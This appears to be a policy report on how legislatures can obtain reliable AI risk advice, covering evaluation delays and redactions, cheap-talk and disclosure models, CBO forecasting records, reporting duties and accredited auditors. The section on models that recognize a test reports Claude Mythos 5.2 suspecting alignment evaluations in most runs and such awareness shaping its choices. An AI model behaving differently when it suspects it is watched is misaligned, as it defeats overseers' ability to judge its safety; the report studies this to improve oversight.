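METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so full disclosure would not have settled the question of risk.

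Early access to a model does not guarantee early advice. METR (2026) published its observations on an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, though they were dated September 23. On METR's trend, the time horizon would have grown by nearly 30 percent in those 47 days. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. If a government stops its agency from publishing, the delay is much longer, however quickly the agency's staff work.

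Testing can also fail to find a model's limits. In June METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on what the model could do. It concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it relied partly on background information, including some from Anthropic. A legislator therefore cannot conclude that a model has no dangerous abilities just because testers found none.

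The most informative tests may also be the most dangerous to run. After the July incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On October 1, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most testing, with monitoring during each test and tighter limits on internet access. The pause was responsible, but for about two months AISI could not produce some of the evidence that lawmakers most needed.

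### Models that recognize a test

An AI model may behave better than usual when it recognizes that it is being tested, which is a problem for testers. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. AISI published the finding in December, and 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, relayed it.

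The problem extends beyond one test. METR's *Notes* describes a November study of 19 alignment evaluations and 36 capability evaluations. The study found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap.

Anthropic has found signs that models' awareness of being tested affects what they do. Its investigators looked at Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits, cheema (2026) reports in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43 percent of the transcripts, they linked this awareness to a choice the model made. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36 percent. cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much the behavior changed, or in which direction.

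The 96 percent and 43 percent figures measure different things. A model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would, so neither figure proves that Mythos 5.2 is less safe in ordinary use. But they make a clean result in an alignment test weaker evidence of safety. A bad result can also mislead, if the model mistook a real target for part of a game. Suspicion matters less when a model succeeds at a test of ability, because a working attack shows that the model can carry one out, whatever it suspected.

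A model may behave differently when it suspects a test, and outside readers cannot correct for this from a summary score. A committee questioning AISI could ask how often the model suspected a test and whether its behaviour changed in those runs. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) argues that overseeing models while they are in use matters more because developers can't yet guarantee that the models will behave as intended. Advice based on testing before release therefore needs updating with evidence from after release.

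### Ways to shorten the delay

One remedy is a living report that is updated as evidence changes. METR's page on time horizons is an example, with a dated list of new models and corrections. But METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and in August the page still had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. A small office could explain risks and laws in a stable main report and put scores in a short annex, updated after each major release. Annual updates would be too slow for the annex because the time horizon grows about sevenfold in a year.

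A standing expert panel saves the months an office would spend finding advisers for each study and checking them for conflicts of interest. The EU's scientific panel could hold a special meeting on escaped models in October because the Commission had already appointed its members. A panel that serves a legislature could likewise review an answer prepared in two weeks. But any blind spot the members share would affect every study, so the office should replace some of them regularly and invite outside critics.

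Staff with security clearances could read an agency's test results before publication, as Carter did with classified missile studies, but they would need permission to tell members anything useful about them. METR's agreement with Anthropic is a possible template, because it let METR disclose that the company had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it. A cleared analyst with the same right could warn a committee that secret results contradicted a minister's public statement, without revealing how an attack worked. Clearance would not help if the agency refused to share the results or the developer had never supplied the model.

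Offices can also use AI themselves. GAO's *AI Strategy* (August 2026) aims to make staff more productive and speed up their work for Congress. GAO is developing tools to find patterns in data and automate routine tasks. An AI Council led by its chief technology officer and chief scientist reviews proposed uses. Staff must review AI-generated content, tie it to verifiable sources and disclose it before it can inform a study. They may not use AI to replace first-hand evidence from site visits and interviews.

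These rules slow GAO's work but protect its main asset, both parties' trust in its facts. METR's results on judgment also support human review. A model may be good at finding every published test of a hacking tool but bad at deciding which test is relevant to a bill.

Modest time savings could still make a large difference. Suppose that reading, sorting evidence and drafting take up eight months of a 19-month study, and that AI halves this time. The study would take 15 months, and the time horizon would grow by a factor of 12 during the study rather than 22. AI would do little to shorten the wait for agencies to comment on a draft.

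GAO has not shown that it can save this much. The strategy gives no figure for time saved, and GAO still needs to develop ways to track the costs and benefits. GAO rates its data and infrastructure as "foundational", the earliest of three stages, and the other four parts of the strategy as "developing". It plans to create measures of results before it updates the strategy in 2027.

Using commercial models would also make GAO dependent in a new way on companies it may have to assess. The strategy calls for contract terms that protect GAO's data, but when GAO studies a developer's safety record, it should also avoid relying on that developer's model to select or summarize the evidence.

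## When lawmakers can rely on a risk judgment

A legislator who cannot repeat a test has to decide how far to trust the people who ran it. They may know far more than she does but want her to reach a particular conclusion. Economists have worked out how much a listener can learn from such an expert, and when it helps to consult a second one.

### Advice from a biased expert

When an employer asks job applicants whether they are good workers, they all say yes, so the answer is useless. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture uses this example to introduce the model in Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In the model, an expert advises a listener who wants something slightly different and cannot check the advice, and the expert faces no penalty for what they say. Crawford and Sobel found that the expert will, in effect, report only the range in which the truth lies.

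Suppose the risk from an AI system lies somewhere between 0 (harmless) and 1 (intolerable), and a lawmaker considers every value equally likely. A testing agency learns the exact value and sends her a message. She then chooses how strict a rule to impose, also from 0 to 1. She wants the rule to match the risk, and her loss is the square of the gap between them, so a mistake twice as large is four times as bad. The agency's loss is calculated the same way, except that it wants the rule to be 0.05 below the risk.

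An agency asked for exact risk figures would not keep reporting them honestly. If the risk is 0.60, the agency wants a rule suited to a risk of 0.55, so it reports 0.55. A lawmaker who knows about this bias adds 0.05 back, so the agency reports 0.50 instead, and the adjustments continue until the lawmaker can learn nothing about the risk from the reports.

Broad categories work better. Suppose "low" means a risk below 0.53, "medium" means 0.53 to 0.87, and "high" means above 0.87. The lawmaker sets the strictness of the rule at the middle of the reported range: 0.27, 0.70 or 0.93. If the risk is 0.60, reporting "medium" leads to a rule 0.15 stricter than the agency wants, but reporting "low" would lead to one 0.28 too lenient, so the agency tells the truth.

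When the risk is at a cut point, the agency must be equally happy with the message on either side, or it would shift the boundary. The rule it wants, 0.05 below the cut point, must therefore lie halfway between the lawmaker's two responses. This makes each category wider than the one above it by four times the bias, or 0.20. If the top category has width w, three categories fill the scale when w + (w + 0.20) + (w + 0.40) = 1, which gives w = 0.133 and cut points at about 0.53 and 0.87. Four categories cannot fit, because 4w + 1.20 = 1 would make w negative.

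In this example, the agency's reassurances are much less precise than its warnings, because "low" covers more than half of the scale and "high" only about an eighth. A committee told that an AI system is safe should therefore ask for details, but it can take a warning from the same agency almost at face value.

Three messages is the best case, and any smaller number is also possible under the general theorem given in lecture notes from Columbia University. For instance, if lawmakers ignore whatever the agency tells them, the agency has no reason to choose its words carefully.

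A larger bias leaves fewer credible messages. The last column of the table compares the lawmaker's expected loss with her expected loss if she chose 0.50 without advice.

| Agency's bias | Most messages possible | Cut points | Expected loss that advice removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.36, 0.64, 0.84, 0.96 | 92% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.53, 0.87 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.70 | 63% |
| 0.25 | 1 (the same as no advice) | None | 0% |

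The example also gives a reason to let the agency set the rule. With a bias of 0.05, the lawmaker's expected loss is 0.016 if she takes the agency's advice and decides for herself. If the agency set the rule, the rule would always be 0.05 too lenient, and her loss would be only 0.0025. But industry has more to gain from influencing an agency that can block products, as Stigler's theory predicts. If the new power pushed the agency's bias above about 0.13, she would have done better to keep the decision.

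### Where the assumptions fail

The agency in the example knows the risk exactly, but real testers often do not. A vague report may therefore mean that an agency is unsure or that it is distorting what it knows. A committee can get some indication of which by asking what further test would narrow the range.

The lawmaker also has to know whether the agency would rather alarm her or reassure her. An agency that expected a bigger budget after a frightening report might want her to act as if the risk were 0.05 higher. The cut points would then be at 0.13 and 0.47, and alarm would be the vague message, covering any risk above 0.47. AISI's warning to the prime minister in November 2026 suited plans he had already made, so she can't safely assume that every government tester prefers to reassure.

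Agencies also often publish evidence that others can check. For instance, outsiders could rerun many of CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2. Crawford and Sobel's model fits secret tests of unreleased systems better, because outsiders have nothing to compare the agency's summary with.

Finally, the agency may choose what to find out. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2018) points out that an expert who plans to withhold a detail has no reason to spend money learning it. If a less detailed study is always available and costs less, the expert will choose it and then report everything she found. An agency could therefore answer every question from Congress honestly and still remain ignorant, because it had avoided the tests most likely to embarrass anyone. The EPA's requirement of political support before a study begins would have the same effect.

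### When a second expert helps

Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A model of expertise*, found that the value of consulting a second expert depends on that expert's bias. A decision-maker who consults two experts in turn never gains from hearing both if they are biased in the same direction, but always gains if their biases are opposed. Even then, a single round of advice does not reveal the whole truth, though an extended debate in which the experts can rebut each other may.

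If depending on developers inclines both CAISI and AISI to reassure lawmakers, a lawmaker who hears "low risk" from each learns little more than she would from one. Two private auditors chosen by a developer would raise the same problem.

But the theory assumes that both experts know the truth, so it leaves no honest mistakes for a second expert to catch. Real testers make mistakes, so the agreement between CAISI and AISI on GLM-5.2 is better evidence against a testing error than against a shared bias.

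In October 2026 the Commons committee heard from former employees, AI companies and AISI. The hearing came close to the debate that Krishna and Morgan recommend, but the witnesses did not have equal information. A former employee may know nothing about the company's newest model, and a campaign group has probably never had access to an unreleased one.

If Bimber is right that serving rival parties makes a legislative office neutral, the office has no strong bias in either direction. That makes it a better second expert than one with an opposing bias, but it usually lacks the information that the theory assumes it has.

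### What silence tells a lawmaker

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of this theory into two traditions. In Crawford and Sobel's, experts can say anything. In the other, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began in 1981, experts can withhold evidence but cannot lie about it, because others can verify what they disclose. The second tradition fits a published test report, which other researchers can examine.

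In an example from Milgrom's *Good news and bad news* (1981), buyers assume that any information a salesman withholds is unfavorable to his product. Suppose, similarly, that five developers have each measured how dangerous their model is, and their results are 1 (safest), 2, 3, 4 and 5. If none of them published, a lawmaker would assume each had the average, 3. The developers with a 1 or a 2 would look safer by publishing, so they publish. The average of the remaining three is 4, so the developer with a 3 publishes too. The developer with a 4 then publishes to avoid a presumed 4.5, and the lawmaker can infer that the one silent developer has a 5.

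Lawmakers can assume the worst from developers' silence only if publishing is cheap and everyone knows that the developers have results. Duke University's *Disclosure models* (2025) explains that otherwise silence need not mean the worst, since developers may have nothing to report.

How much this matters depends on how likely the agency is to have no result. If an agency always wants the risk to look as low as possible, and there is a one-in-ten chance that it has no result, it will publish any result below about 0.76 on the scale from 0 to 1 and withhold the rest. A lawmaker who hears nothing should then assume a risk of about 0.76. If the chance is one in two, the cutoff for publishing and the risk to assume both fall to about 0.59. An agency could make it clear that its silence is not due to a lack of results by publishing a list of the models it has tested, with dates, even before it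 releases any findings.

Under a blanket ban on publication, the agency is silent whatever it found, so the lawmaker has no reason to change her starting assumption of 0.50. In the first case, with a one-in-ten chance of no result, she would have assumed 0.76 when the agency was silent. The ban therefore makes an untested or dangerous model look safer to her.

The reported halt at CAISI covered public reports on the capabilities of leading models, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, but the GLM-5.2 assessment still came out. If officials decide case by case what to publish, the absence of a CAISI report on an American model reflects their preferences as well as CAISI's results. Congress could still infer something from which reports officials allow, but only if it knew which models CAISI had tested.

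### Two forecasts of the same economy

The US budget offers a rare chance to measure what a legislature gains from having its own source of information. An interviewee in Statecraft's *How to Forecast the American Budget* recalls that Congress depended on the executive for all its budget information before the mid-1970s. After a dispute with the president over spending it had ordered, Congress created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). CBO and the White House have both forecast the economy ever since, and their forecasts can be checked against public data on what happened.

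CBO (2023) compared the two records with a consensus of about 50 private forecasts. The table gives the results for forecasts over five years, in percentage points. The average error measures bias, and a positive figure means that the forecasts were too high on average. The typical error is the root mean square error, which counts misses in both directions and gives more weight to large ones. CBO (2025) updated the comparison and added the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

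| Five-year forecast | Average error: CBO | White House | Private | Typical error: CBO | White House | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of real output | +0.2 | +0.5 | +0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Unemployment rate | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Consumer price inflation | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Interest rate on 10-year Treasury notes | +0.9 | +0.5 | +1.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

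The White House overestimated growth and underestimated unemployment, as one would expect from a government that wants its policies to look good. Overestimating growth by half a point a year makes the projected economy about 2.5 percent too large after five years. CBO's errors in the same direction were less than half as large. On interest rates, though, the White House was less biased than either CBO or the private forecasters.

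CBO's forecasts are only slightly more accurate than the White House's. The White House's typical error on growth was 1.2 points, and removing its average optimism would reduce this to about 1.1, the same as CBO's. CBO therefore gave Congress a less biased forecast, but one that was otherwise hardly more accurate. Large errors also tended to occur at the same time, because all the forecasters failed to anticipate recessions, shifts in productivity and the pandemic. Another forecaster with the same data and methods would probably have missed them too.

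CBO evaluated its own forecasts here, although anyone can check its arithmetic against the published figures. It has also made forecasts that were too pessimistic. *Hubris in Scorekeeping*, a critical commentary, notes that after the 2017 tax cuts CBO projected average growth of 2.0 percent a year from 2018 to 2024, which proved too low.

Competition with CBO does not seem to have made the White House more careful. *Does agency competition improve the quality of policy analysis?* (Krause and Douglas, 2006) found that fiscal projections from the White House budget office often got worse after Congress created CBO. It also found that the two offices shared information and produced work of similar quality. CBO may not have caused the decline, since the economy may have become harder to forecast. But the findings give lawmakers little reason to expect that a legislative office would improve CAISI's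 work merely by competing with it.

The White House and CBO still disagree about economic growth. CRFB, a group that campaigns for lower deficits, reports in *CBO Releases Economic Projections From 2025 to 2028* that the White House budget office expected growth of about 3 percent a year, while CBO expected about 1.8 percent after 2026. After five years at these rates, the economy would be 6 percent larger in the White House forecast than in CBO's. CRFB's *Trump CEA Projections Tracker* follows separate forecasts by the president's economic advisers and reports that growth and revenue have so far fallen well short of them.

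A member of Congress can look up each forecaster's record on economic growth and discount the White House's figure accordingly. She could not do this for catastrophic risks from AI, because the outcomes are too rare. Suppose one office puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 a year and another at 1 in 100. Ten years without a catastrophe would have a 99 percent probability if the first office is right and 90 percent if the second is, so they would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate. It would take about 250 such years for the evidence to favor the lower estimate by ten to one.

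The budget comparison works better for events that happen often. Testers and legislative offices could both forecast how long a new model's safeguards will hold against expert attack, how far open models will trail closed ones in a year, or how many serious incidents developers will report. After a few years, members could see who had been too optimistic about each. Repeated mistakes about the steps leading up to a catastrophe would be a good reason to distrust an office's judgment about catastrophe itself, though a good record would not prove that judgment right.

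Economic statistics are mostly public, so CBO can make a forecast without the White House's permission. But an office that wanted to make its own judgment of an unreleased AI model would need evidence that someone else holds.

### A duty to report to the legislature

The most direct way to supply that evidence is to require testers to send their results to the legislature. The Inspector General Act is a partial American precedent. Under the Act, an inspector general who finds an especially serious problem reports it to the head of the agency, who must pass the report to Congress within seven days. The agency head can add comments but cannot withhold the report. A similar rule for CAISI would let the commerce secretary dispute a finding in front of the committees but not withhold it from them.

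The FRONTIER Act calls for an annual independent audit of large developers, according to its sponsors' summary, Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). Developers would publish a redacted version of the report and send the report to the under secretary of commerce, the attorney general and state attorneys general who had opted in. The summary does not list Congress as a recipient. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026), assessment reports sent to the under secretary would also be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. That exemption would not in itself stop a congressional committee from demanding the reports, but the committee would have to know what to ask for.

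A president could veto a bill creating a duty to report, and Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override. In Britain the government could defeat the measure with its Commons majority. The European Parliament could ask for a similar rule but would normally have to wait for the Commission to propose one. Officials could also weaken the duty after it became law by replacing the people who report. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025, despite their legal duties to Congress.

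A duty to send finished reports to legislators would add almost no work for the agency, but it could reduce the agency's access to models. Developers that now volunteer their models might stop if they expected legislators to leak the results. The duty would therefore work best alongside compulsory testing. It should also list the tests that the agency must run after each major release, because otherwise the agency could investigate less and still comply.

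### Legislative staff who read the full results

GAO or a new congressional office could employ a few analysts with security clearances to read the full results and advise members. Even a warning that members should read an unpublished result on a particular model would restore much of the information that a publication ban removes.

This arrangement is cheap. Five specialists at, say, $250,000 a year each, including benefits, would cost $1.25 million, about a fifth of the sum that members have requested for reviving OTA. Recruitment might be a bigger obstacle than the budget, given what AI developers offer.

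The executive could block this arrangement more easily than a statutory duty, because it controls classified documents and can insist that a cleared analyst has no need to see them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents on its voluntary testing system, despite an agreement in September with Protect Democracy, the nonprofit that had sued for them. Congress has stronger rights than a nonprofit and can withhold money, but enforcing those rights could take longer than the model in question stays in use. The party in control of a committee could also decide which members the analysts may brief.

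There is also a theoretical objection. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) extended Crawford and Sobel's model to a decision-maker with some information of her own, and found that this can make the expert's messages less informative. The reason may be that a lawmaker with her own estimate reacts less to any one message, so the agency risks less by slanting it. The objection is weak when staff read the agency's actual results, because they can check its summary against them. It is a better argument against relying on a small office that has only a rough idea of the risk.

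### Accredited evaluators outside government

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a third arrangement, in which a federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors against minimum standards and assign them to developers. Developers who opted in would pay fees into the system. In the paper, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh object that AI companies now either test their own models or choose the firms that do. They also argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have reduced federal agencies' independence.

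Neutral assignment is the most important part. An auditor that needs a developer to rehire it next year has a reason to be lenient, and so does every other auditor competing for that developer's business. Under Krishna and Morgan's result, hiring two of them would not solve the problem. If the clearinghouse assigned auditors and paid them from a common fund, an auditor would lose less by delivering bad news.

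The FRONTIER Act takes a step in this direction. According to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, licensed verification organizations would continually assess whether very large developers' safety frameworks adequately reduce catastrophic risk. According to PolicyRisk, these organizations would have broad immunity from lawsuits, except in some cases of death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. Immunity would encourage firms to enter a risky business and would protect them from developers that sued over harsh reports. It would also protect a firm that carelessly declared a dangerous model safe, so the threat of losing its license would have to deter such carelessness.

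Developers would pay most of the direct cost through fees, but the government would need enough expert staff to recognize a bad audit. Because the fees in the clearinghouse proposal are voluntary, the companies that most needed scrutiny could stay out unless Congress made participation a condition of release. Congress could also fail to act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the FRONTIER Act, but no action after the House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced in July.

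Moving the tests outside government would not by itself keep politics out of them. An administration could refuse to accredit a critical evaluator, or favor lenient ones when renewing licenses. Fixed license terms and published reasons for each refusal would make this harder. Sending the full audit to a legislative committee and the licensing official at the same time would also help, because Congress would then see any bad news before anyone in the executive could soften it.
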